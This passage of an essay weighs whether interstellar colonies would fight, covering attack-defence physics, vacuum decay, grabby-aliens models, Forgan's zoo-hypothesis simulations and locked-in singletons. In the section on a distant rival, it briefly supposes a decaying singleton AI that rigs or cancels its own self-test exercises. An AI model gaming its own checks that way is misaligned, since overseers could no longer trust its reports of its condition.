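The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a related case in his book *Dark Skies* (2020), which inspired Torres before it came out. He fears that settling space would bring more violent wars, totalitarian rule, weaker restraints on dangerous technology, and settlers who become alien to each other. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* describes another of his dangers, "planetoid bombs", which are asteroids deliberately steered into a planet. According to Centauri Dreams' *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney would ban space colonies and space mining but keep weather satellites and projects that protect the Earth.

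His list mainly concerns the space around the Sun, where messages take hours at most, so most of the dangers on it do not depend on light-speed delay. Some of them shrink with distance. An asteroid moving at 30 kilometres per second could cross the inner Solar System within months, but would take about 42,000 years to arrive from Proxima Centauri.

*Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) compares each of the dangers Deudney describes with the danger if everyone stayed on Earth. Bases across the Solar System would make it easier to steer an asteroid at Earth, but also easier to deflect one already on its way. People will probably redesign their bodies and brains whether or not they settle space, and distant laboratories might make dangerous research safer. Gottlieb takes the combination of alienation and war more seriously. He cites the novels of *The Expanse*, in which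 settlers born in the asteroid belt come to see Earth's people as less than human and bombard them. He still concludes, without much confidence, that we should colonize space.

### Ćirković's reply

The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, first objects to Torres's assumptions about psychology. Aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin evolved through natural selection. Software minds that copy themselves easily and have plenty of room would not inherit these drives unless someone built them in, so he expects them to be much more peaceful than humans.

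However, the security dilemma does not require aggressive drives. Two calm and intelligent machines could each arm because neither could verify the other's intentions. Natural selection might also return among postbiological minds. Ćirković himself argues that an agent devoted to making spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips and leave more successors. Hanson's frontier would favour the same kind of agent.

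Ćirković's second objection, about logistics, is stronger. Attackers would have to bring everything with them, while defenders would already have factories and sensors in place. Desperate defenders could also destroy whatever the attackers had come for, apart from the star itself. Even if settlers had claimed 99% of the Milky Way's stars, more than a billion would remain, so an attacker that wanted a star could take an undefended one. That option would disappear once every star had an owner, but conquest would still have to yield more resources than it consumed.

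He also thinks Torres treats all distances alike. He considers delays of years or decades comparable to those of ancient empires, especially for people with very long lives, so he thinks only much longer delays would have the effects Torres describes. Gottlieb follows Kohler's stricter estimate, which limits governable space to about six light-months, far short of the nearest star. They disagree about whether neighbouring stars could share a government, but war does not follow even if Kohler is right.

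### The cost of attack and defence

In a June 2026 piece for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin presents an analysis of war between two civilizations that have each settled a whole galaxy and reached the limits of technology. The analysis considers three kinds of weapon.

*Lasers* give no warning, because the beam arrives with the first light that could reveal it. If a civilization could combine the output of enough stars into a 10^35-watt beam, it could blow the Earth apart in about two thousandths of a second. But attackers in Andromeda would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could predict a star's position at that time, but not that of a habitat that kept changing course at random.

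*Missiles* can steer towards moving targets. At 0.9c, a one-kilogram missile has as much energy as 28 million tons of TNT, but defenders can deflect it. If they disable its engines and push it sideways at one metre per second a year before impact, it will miss by 31,500 kilometres, more than twice the width of the Earth.

Invasion fleets have to slow down, which means pointing bright exhaust at the defenders, possibly for thousands of years. They then have to fight an established civilization, and supplies can't reach them in time.

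A missile takes D/v years to cover D light-years at a fraction v of light speed, and the light from its launch takes D years. Defenders who see the launch therefore have D/v − D years to prepare:

| Distance | Missile at 0.5c | Missile at 0.9c | Missile at 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri | 4.2 years | 6 months | 16 days |
| 10 light-years | 10 years | 13 months | 37 days |
| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 years | 11,000 years | 1,000 years |
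| Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

Wiblin concludes that a prepared galaxy would be extremely hard to conquer, and that attackers would use up far more resources than they could gain. Even an agent that cared only about making paperclips would end up with more of them by not attacking.

The defender's advantage is smaller between neighbouring stars, because defenders have less warning of missiles and attackers can aim using more recent information, but mobility would still help. If a habitat drifting between the stars changed its speed by 10 metres per second, after 20 years it could be 6.3 million kilometres from its predicted position. A beam with a radius of 300 kilometres would cover only about one part in 440 million of the area where the habitat might be.

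A new colony could not hide this way, because most of its people and factories would be on one or two planets. Ćirković doubts that descendants of the same civilization would ever differ hugely in technology, but a century-old colony might face a neighbour with a thousand times its industry. The early period of settlement is probably the most dangerous. Strategists have hardly studied interstellar war, so even the case for defence dominance rests on rough calculations about machines not yet built.

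### Two colonies ten light-years apart

Suppose colony B starts building an array of giant lasers in year 0. Colony A, ten light-years away, sees the construction in year 10. The lasers might be weapons, but B might also need them to push its ships or deflect incoming missiles.

If A asks what the lasers are for, the question arrives in year 20 and the answer comes back in year 30. If A instead launches missiles at 0.9c as soon as it sees the construction, they arrive in year 21. To call them off by radio, A would have to send the order within 13 months of the launch, long before it could hear B's explanation. B would have had 21 years to finish the lasers, so if the work took five, the missiles would arrive 16 years too late to prevent it.

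Delay therefore makes reassurance slow and a first strike less useful. But it takes nothing away from A's time to prepare a defence. Suppose B is really building missiles, needs five years, and launches them at 0.9c as soon as they are ready. They arrive just after the start of year 16, six years after A saw the first signs. A's information was ten years old, but the missiles had to cross the same ten light-years as the news. In general,

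warning = construction time + D/v − D

For lasers the warning is the construction time alone, and for weapons built in secret it could be much shorter.

Whether A should strike first depends mainly on how well it can defend itself. Suppose a first strike would remove the threat, but A would lose 30 units, including losses from B's retaliation. If A would lose 100 units in an attack by B, it gains by striking whenever it thinks the chance of such an attack is above 30%. If A can reduce that loss to 20 units by spreading out and keeping its habitats moving, and this takes few resources, it should not strike even if certain that B will attack. These precautions also do not threaten B, so they need not start an arms race, whereas building its own giant lasers might.

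### Deterrence when retaliation takes centuries

A colony that could not stop an attack might still deter one by threatening to retaliate. At ten light-years, an attack at 0.9c and a reply at the same speed together take about 22 years. The attacker compares an immediate gain G with a later loss L, much as Andy did when he considered cheating Earl. The threat works if

L × e^(−rT) > G

where T is the delay in years and r is the attacker's yearly discount rate. If the loss is ten times the gain, retaliation after 22 years deters anyone who discounts the future by less than about 10% a year. From one side of the Milky Way to the other, an attack and a reply take about 222,000 years, and the limit falls to about 0.001%. Human leaders who expected to be dead by then might ignore the threat, but software minds that expected to be alive could take it seriously.

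To be deterred, an attacker must also believe that the victim's weapons would survive and that somebody would still use them, even though retaliation could no longer save anyone. Hidden machines with fixed orders to retaliate would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could set them off, and a message calling off their missiles might arrive too late.

The difficulty of identifying an attacker, which worries Torres, depends more on the number of colonies than on distance. Only about a dozen stars lie within ten light-years of the Sun, so there would be few suspects, and the light of a launch would show where it came from. In a crowded galaxy, an attacker could first move its launchers into empty space so that the launch site would not identify it. Deterrence is therefore least reliable where there are many colonies, but colonies that can defend themselves well do not need it.

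### The case for peaceful separation

If defenders have the advantage over attackers, colonies with incompatible values do not need a common government to be safe from conquest. Wiblin expects a "stable patchwork" in which whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it. Separation also makes it less likely that local disasters will destroy every colony. If each of ten colonies had an independent 10% chance of destroying itself, the chance that all ten did would be one in ten billion. Gottlieb notes that this protection is weaker against dangers that can spread between colonies, such as a hostile AI.

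Ćirković values diversity itself. He argues that Torres's reasoning would also justify suppressing diversity on Earth, where people will be able to redesign their minds and enemies are much easier to reach. He finds this conclusion repugnant because free choice produces diversity, and religious wars, genocides and political purges came from attempts to impose uniformity.

Torres can answer part of this, because a state can protect people who differ without making them alike, and Torres argues that no such state could span the stars. But Ćirković's history also gives a singleton reason for caution, since sending fleets to correct colonies whose values had drifted would start a war to impose uniformity. Ćirković acknowledges that much of his objection could apply to Bostrom's singleton.

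A colony that hated its neighbours' way of life might attack them even if war took a lot of resources. Torres imagines one that wants to end all suffering by killing everything that can suffer. Ćirković expects fanatics to find that spreading their beliefs by radio takes fewer resources than war, and Wiblin suggests that they might get what they want through trade. Neither radio nor trade would satisfy a colony that wanted its neighbours dead, so peace with it would depend on its neighbours' defences.

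Those defences would also keep rescuers out of a colony that tortured its own people, which is one reason to send nightwatchmen with the first ships.

### Harms that cross any distance

Missile defences would be useless if one colony could accidentally destroy everything around it. Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that settling the galaxy would make such a disaster almost inevitable. The danger exists only if colonies are numerous, powerful enough to cause the disaster, and independent enough to make different choices. Each new colony adds another chance of failure, and a single failure could destroy all the others.

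Stone's main example is vacuum decay. Empty space may be only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If any region fell to a lower energy, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached by altering the effective laws of physics (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025, *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*).

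Calculations with today's theory of particles suggest that the vacuum is metastable, but they extend the theory to energies far beyond any reached in experiments, and Ćirković calls the question pure speculation. Even if the vacuum is metastable, deliberately triggering its decay may be impossible. Stone guesses that it would take at least the energy of a star.

The other proposed dangers vary in how much they assume:

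| Danger | What it assumes | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Armed probes that copy themselves | Known physics, but untried engineering | Good, if defenders find them early |
| A weapon that scatters a galaxy's stars | The energy in more than 3,000 suns' worth of matter, with no known way to release it | At least ten million years to respond |
| Artificial vacuum decay | A metastable vacuum that someone can trigger | None known within the causal horizon |
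| Faster-than-light attack | New physics | Unknown |
| An idea that ruins any civilization that hears it | Speculative psychology | Refusing to listen |

Stone accepts that each danger can probably be dismissed on its own, but suspects that at least one or two are real. His estimate of the probability that such dangers exist and could destroy a galactic civilization varies between 20% and 70%. One commenter replies that a civilization using the full power of a star would be almost invulnerable unless physicists are badly wrong. The commenter would call these dangers "unacknowledged tail risks" instead of probable doom. That description seems safer for vacuum decay, because the estimates are guesses about theories that do not yet exist.

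Speed alone would not save ships from destruction that spread at the speed of light, although another comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggests that ships flying apart at nearly that speed could escape. The destruction would take 100,000 years to catch a ship travelling at 0.99c with a head start of 1,000 light-years. The expansion of the universe offers more protection, because even destruction spreading that fast could never get past the causal horizon.

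### Rivalry, indifference and shared danger

Colonies are most likely to fight while they are young, close together and tied to planets, especially if they want the same stars or expect to be attacked. Colonies with mature defences and enough resources of their own have much less reason to fight, and may become indifferent to each other long before they lose contact. The break-up would then end the singleton without bringing back the competitive pressure that rivals put on each other.

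If physics allows a disaster like vacuum decay, a dangerous experiment in one colony could threaten every other colony inside its causal horizon. The colonies would then have a reason to agree on limits for such experiments, even if they were indifferent to each other, held very different values and were safe from invasion.

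## Alien civilizations as outside rivals

Colonies could agree among themselves to limit dangerous experiments, but they could not make such an agreement with a civilization they had never heard of. A singleton rules out rivals only among the descendants of its own world. It can lock its colonies' values, put a nightwatchman on every ship or keep everyone at home, but none of these measures affects aliens who originated around another star. Aliens within reach might destroy the singleton, or they might provide the outside competition it lacks. How much they matter depends on how many there are and how soon the two sides would meet.

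### When expanding civilizations would meet

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model what they call "grabby" civilizations. Each one starts in a single place, spreads in every direction at a constant speed and visibly changes the space it takes. It stops only where it meets another grabby civilization, and no other can begin inside its territory. The model's three parameters are a power, a birth rate and a speed.

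The power describes how the chance of advanced life grows with time. Life may have to pass several "hard steps", each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are *n* such steps, the chance that a planet has passed them all by time *t* grows in proportion to t^n. With six steps, a planet with twice as much time has 64 times the chance.

On the rare planets that complete all the hard steps, the gaps between steps tend to be equal, however difficult each step is, and the time left after the last step tends to be the same length. Earth should be habitable for about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. If *e* steps divide that period into *e* + 1 equal gaps, then 5.4/(*e* + 1) = 1.1, which gives about 3.9 steps. The same calculation with the gap before life first appeared, about 0.4 billion years, gives 12.5 steps. Hanson and colleagues use a power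 of 6 as their middle estimate and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

Hanson and colleagues use today's date to estimate how often grabby civilizations appear. They assume that if humans ever start one, it will be soon in cosmic terms, and that its rank among all such starting dates is equally likely to be anywhere from first to last. Most other grabby civilizations would then probably start within some billions of years of now. The date counts as evidence even if humans never expand. They compare this to someone on a strange planet who judges its gravity from how high they could jump, without jumping.

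Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations spread at more than half the speed of light, because nobody has seen one. Suppose a civilization starts a billion light-years away. Its light reaches Earth after a billion years. If its ships travel at a tenth of light speed, they arrive 9 billion years after the light, so people on Earth would have a very long time to see the civilization coming. At nine-tenths of light speed, they would have only about 110 million years. If most such civilizations were slow, it would be surprising that nobody has seen one.

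With all three numbers, they can simulate how long our descendants would expand before meeting anyone:

| Chance that the first meeting has happened | Half of light speed, power of 6 | Three-quarters of light speed, power of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25% | 490 million years | 190 million years |
| 75% | 2.2 billion years | 880 million years |

If our descendants stayed at home instead of expanding, they would wait at least twice as long to meet the aliens. Each civilization would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. *Grabby Aliens*, a summary of the model, gives a rate of roughly one civilization per million galaxies. The Milky Way has about as many stars as a thousand average galaxies, so the rate is about one per thousand galaxies like ours. A singleton confined to the Milky Way would therefore be unlikely to find a grabby rival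 that had started there.

Quiet civilizations, which stay small, die young or leave few traces, could be more common than grabby ones. Hanson and colleagues estimate that there would have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for each grabby one for us to expect that even one other has ever existed in our galaxy. The ratio would have to exceed 10 million for us to expect one that is active now, assuming each lasts a million years.

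### Reasoning from an early date

Much of the case for grabby aliens rests on the claim that humans have arrived surprisingly early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last 2,000 times as long. If their planets can support advanced life, the power law implies that nearly all such life should arise long after today. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce it. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, which sets a deadline for new civilizations to arise.

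A simpler explanation is that small, long-lived stars are poorly suited to life. Their habitable planets orbit so close that one side may always face the star, and flares may strip away the air. In that case, humans are not especially early, and no deadline is needed to explain when they appeared. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path much like Earth's.

Even people who agree about the stars can disagree about how to reason from our own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random pick from all civilizations that ever exist, so we should favour theories that make our situation typical. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour theories in proportion to how many civilizations are in our situation. Suppose two theories are equally likely before we consider our own date and star:

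| | Sparse universe | Crowded universe |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations that ever exist | 10 | 1,000 |
| Those with a date and star like ours | 5 | 100 |
| Probability by self-sampling | 83% | 17% |
| Probability by self-indication | 5% | 95% |

Self-sampling and self-indication lead to opposite conclusions from the same evidence because self-sampling compares proportions of all civilizations (half against a tenth), while self-indication compares the number of civilizations (5 against 100).

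Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) found a similar split with a much fuller model. Under self-indication, our future light cone (everything a signal sent from here could ever reach) almost certainly contains many grabby civilizations. Under one version of self-sampling, there is about an 85% chance that it contains none. Olson (2020) also found that self-indication favours a higher rate of expanding civilizations, although our existence at this date limits how high the rate can be.

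Cook thinks Hanson and colleagues implicitly used self-sampling, yet his own version of it contradicts their conclusion, largely because his starting assumptions give considerable probability to long-lived stars being uninhabitable. Someone certain that planets around these stars can support advanced life should expect grabby aliens even by self-sampling. Astronomers may eventually learn whether the planets can support such life by studying them, but telescopes can't show whether self-sampling is the right assumption.

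The worlds in Cook's model also differ greatly in how crowded they are. In the one that best fits our observations, of a million simulated, about 7,000 grabby civilizations appear in a region the size of today's observable universe. The part we can still affect is about 4.5% of that, so it would contain about 300 of them. Light from the nearest would probably take another 1.5 billion years to reach Earth. In another world he describes, only 150 appear in the same region, about seven of them within our reach, and the typical wait to see one is 20 billion years.

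### The case that we are alone

A universe with hundreds of billions of galaxies can still contain only one civilization if the steps to intelligent life are hard enough. Cook uses average waiting times for a step that range from a billion years to 10^20 billion years, because nobody knows how hard the steps were. The observable universe has about 5 × 10^20 rocky planets. If intelligent life needed one step with the longest waiting time, life would complete that step on about 25 of those planets in 5 billion years. If it needed two such steps, the expected number of planets where life completed both would be less than a billionth of a billionth.

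The even spacing of evolutionary steps on Earth cannot rule out that a singleton would be alone, since hard steps look evenly spaced whether they are difficult or nearly impossible. By Cook's self-sampling estimate, a singleton is more likely to be alone, in which case its only rivals would be its own colonies.

Seeing no alien civilizations is weaker evidence that we are alone than it seems. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread between stars without making changes visible from other galaxies. Astronomers have looked for civilizations that harvest the energy of whole galaxies and found no obvious ones, but machines that use less energy could still exist. The paper recommends searching for faint signs and for artifacts closer to Earth, for example in detailed images of the Moon.

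Hanson and colleagues also allow that aliens might change the space they occupy only subtly. In that case, the empty sky could no longer be used to estimate how fast they expand, and slower aliens might already be in view. Astronomers could then look for long circular arcs where alien territory meets untouched space. Such neighbours might be closer than the original model implies, though the fact that nobody has taken over the Solar System still limits their number.

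### Clubs and cliques

Aliens might also be numerous but united, in which case a young singleton would meet a single older order. The zoo hypothesis, for example, proposes that nobody has contacted Earth because civilizations across the galaxy have agreed to leave us alone. A single dissenter could break the agreement, so the civilizations would all need similar customs, perhaps inherited from whichever arose first.

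In 2011 the astronomer Duncan Forgan tested whether such customs could spread, in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*. His simplest model scatters between 100 and 10,000 civilizations at random around a ring that includes the Sun's distance from the galactic centre. Each becomes able to receive signals at a random time. For each civilization and the next to arise, he calculates

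H = c²T² − d²

where T is the time between their arrivals, d is the distance between them and c is the speed of light. If H is positive, a signal from the older one can reach the younger before it is mature enough to develop customs of its own. If H is negative, the signal comes too late. For example, if a civilization arises 20,000 years after its predecessor and 30,000 light-years away, the signal arrives 10,000 years late.

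Forgan calls an unbroken series of positive H values a "chain of culture". In his runs, H kept switching between positive and negative, so the chain broke repeatedly. He got the same result from more detailed simulations that included the history of star formation. Even in a sparse galaxy, where up to 300 million years could pass between one civilization and the next, the chain broke in all 30 runs.

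A broken chain does not show how many separate cultures there are, because a civilization that missed its predecessor's signal might have heard from an older one. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques*, therefore counted the groups:

1. The first civilization to arise becomes the leader of a group.
2. Every later civilization that the leader's signals reach before it matures joins the group, provided that both exist for long enough to communicate.
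3. The earliest civilization left over becomes the leader of a new group, and the process repeats until everyone belongs to one.

When civilizations lasted an average of 100,000 years and nearly all arose within a few million years of each other, more than 1,000 of them formed about three groups. When they arose over hundreds of millions of years, almost every civilization was its own group unless there were more than 300. With 500 civilizations, a single group could form only if the average lifetime exceeded about 250,000 years. Forgan's general conclusions are stricter: lifetimes must be well above a million years, and civilizations must arise close together in time. One very old civilization was not enough to unite the rest.

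These simulations are weak evidence about a singleton's colonies because Forgan's civilizations evolve separately, and each becomes independent if it matures before hearing from anyone else. Colonists bring their culture with them, so by his test every colony would belong to the home world's group from its founding. Forgan expects a group's customs to change afterwards, but he does not model this.

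His comparison of time and distance does apply to colonies. Suppose a colony reforms its institutions every 1,000 years. People at home can learn of one reform and get a reply back before the next only if the colony is within 500 light-years. If it is farther away, each reply arrives after the colony has replaced the institutions it concerns. Whether this matters depends on how far the reforms go, and the same question about drift arises without any aliens.

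The grabby aliens model also cannot show whether a singleton's colonies would become rivals, because it treats each civilization as one expanding sphere and leaves out what happens inside. Hanson and colleagues expect coordination over such distances to be difficult. This is one of their reasons for expecting steady expansion, since a few colonies that chose to stop would rarely stop the others. Citing the model as evidence that colonies separate would therefore be circular. A singleton that kept control of all its colonies might decide to stop expanding, and would then be one of the quiet civilizations that the model leaves out.

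### Selection after contact

Aliens could change a singleton by competing with it once they met, by giving it something to prepare for, or by giving its leaders an excuse to demand unity. Only competition would cause selection between civilizations in the sense of the Price equation, by making some grow at the expense of others.

By the time two civilizations meet, no unclaimed space is left between them, so either can grow in that direction only by taking territory from the other. Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about whether the two would fight or keep peaceful borders. If defenders have the advantage, the borders would mostly stay where they were, and a badly run civilization would keep its galaxies. Each civilization would also meet only a limited number of neighbours, and no daughter civilizations would replace those that failed, so selection among civilizations would be weak.

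Aliens could also limit a singleton before contact by claiming galaxies first. Suppose two civilizations start a billion light-years apart and both expand at half the speed of light. Leaving aside the expansion of space, they meet in the middle after a billion years. If one sets out 100 million years late, the border moves 25 million light-years towards it. With similar neighbours on every side, the late civilization would claim about 14% less volume. A delay of 1,000 years would move the border by only 250 light-years.

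A singleton would thus lose almost nothing to aliens by waiting a few centuries to design a nightwatchman, but if it never left, it would be confined to its home. In this contest, as in Hanson's race for the frontier, the fastest expanders gain the most space, so a decayed government whose probes still worked would claim as much as a healthy one.

### Preparing for a rival nobody has seen

The economist Wim Naudé (2023) argues in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* that people should prepare now for AI from other worlds. In his thought experiment, such AI has followed the course he expects on Earth, improving itself until it becomes a singleton and then spreading through its galaxy. He gives two reasons to fear it. Natural selection and the fear of being overtaken may push civilizations to seize territory, and the "dark forest" hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, implies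 that any civilization that reveals itself risks a pre-emptive attack.

He illustrates the second danger with a game. Earth can broadcast its existence or stay silent. If it broadcasts, aliens near Proxima Centauri can reply, do nothing or strike. Replying and doing nothing are worth zero to both sides. A strike destroys Earth and gives the aliens a gain, because Earth can no longer threaten them. The aliens therefore strike, so Earth does better to stay silent.

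This result depends on the game's assumptions that peaceful contact is worth nothing and that a strike always works and takes no resources. If removing the threat were worth 3 units to the aliens and trading knowledge were worth 5, they would reply. A strike would also be much less attractive against a singleton that had already settled a thousand stars, since the survivors could retaliate. Naudé concedes that his reasoning may project human motives onto AI, which might prefer to cooperate or keep its distance.

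Naudé recommends developing AI faster, keeping economic growth high and expanding into the galaxy. He also repeats other researchers' warning not to look like a rapidly expanding civilization, which is hard to reconcile with his advice to expand. If Hanson and colleagues are roughly right about timing, contact is probably hundreds of millions of years away. Naudé's argument for haste is then weak, because spending an extra century on making AI safe would hardly affect the outcome.

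A civilization would also have to prepare before its colonists left. If the two civilizations are again a billion light-years apart but both expand at 0.8 times the speed of light, their frontiers meet after 625 million years. The home world first sees the aliens after a billion years and learns of the meeting 125 million years later. Whenever both sides start together and expand at more than half the speed of light, their frontiers meet before either home world can see the other. The frontier colonies would have seen the aliens about 70 million years before the meeting, which is plenty of time to build defences, but they would have to decide on their own what to do.

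Locked values could help colonies deal with aliens. If every colony carried the same instructions for first contact, the aliens would meet a consistent policy along the whole frontier. Colonies whose values had drifted might offer peace in one place and attack in another, and the aliens could not know what to expect.

### The threat as a reason for unity

Leaders could also use aliens to justify central control, whether or not the aliens existed. Hanson expects politics to turn towards internal conflict as outside threats weaken, so a government trying to hold its colonies together might emphasize the threat from aliens. It could demand taxes for a common defence and call any colony that refused a danger to the rest.

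Nobody could disprove the threat of alien attack, because the sky would also look empty if fast-moving aliens were on their way. But a colony might reasonably doubt that its taxes bought much protection. Help from across the galaxy would come far too late, so most of its defence would have to be local. It would have stronger reasons to share designs for defences than to obey a distant capital. People might also stop believing in the threat if no aliens appeared for a million years.

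Unity based on fear of aliens would not make the government any better. Real rivals punish a state that wastes its resources, but a government can use imaginary ones to justify the waste. A singleton that relied on this fear could become more centralized while its institutions continued to decay.

### A rival a billion years away

A distant rival can discipline anyone today only if somebody cares about the distant future. A government that discounts the future at a constant rate would need a rate below about 0.0000005% a year to give a defeat in a billion years even 1% of the weight of a defeat now. Human governments discount the future much more steeply. An AI with locked goals might not discount at all, but an AI that patient would have reason to maintain itself even without a rival.

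For most of that time, a singleton would also be neither rewarded for good behaviour nor penalised for bad. If institutions took 1,000 years to decay, it could go through a million such periods before any outsider tested it. Bankruptcy is a slow form of discipline, but it removes some firms every year. A well-designed singleton could rehearse against simulated invaders and correct the weaknesses it found. But it would be running these exercises itself, and if it had begun to decay, it might rig or cancel them.

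Aliens are therefore a poor substitute for nearby rivals. In the faster of the two scenarios above, there is a 1% chance that the first meeting comes within 6 million years, but even that is far longer than any human institution has lasted.

### Aliens and a locked order

Aliens matter more to a singleton that intends to last for billions of years. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could probably keep control of everyone within its territory, and they call alien civilizations "the main exception". The institution could watch its own citizens and stop them from building a rival power, but an alien civilization would have developed out of its sight and might already be stronger when the two met.

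Finnveden and colleagues do not expect alien civilizations to disturb a locked order over the next few million years, because Cook's work suggests that even on assumptions favourable to aliens, the first sighting is probably billions of years away. After that, the outcome would depend on the balance between attack and defence. If nobody could threaten occupied territory, a locked order could last in whatever space it had already claimed. If invasion or destruction were feasible, Finnveden and colleagues think the outcome is hard to predict.

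Some ways of preventing drift would make invasion more dangerous. An institution that banned new technology to keep its values stable could face neighbours who had kept developing theirs. The ban would be much safer if the institution waited until technology had nearly reached its limits, since the neighbours could then have little that it lacked.

Defences would also have to work until the era of isolation, about 150 billion years from now. After that, an institution that controlled its whole group of galaxies would never meet an outsider again. If a locked order's defences had a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing each year, they would have about a 14% chance of failing by then. If the yearly chance were one in 100 billion, the chance of failing before then would be about 78%.

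An advantage for defenders over attackers would protect a locked-in order, whatever its values. If the rulers of a cruel or decayed singleton refused to learn from their alien neighbours, contact might change nothing.
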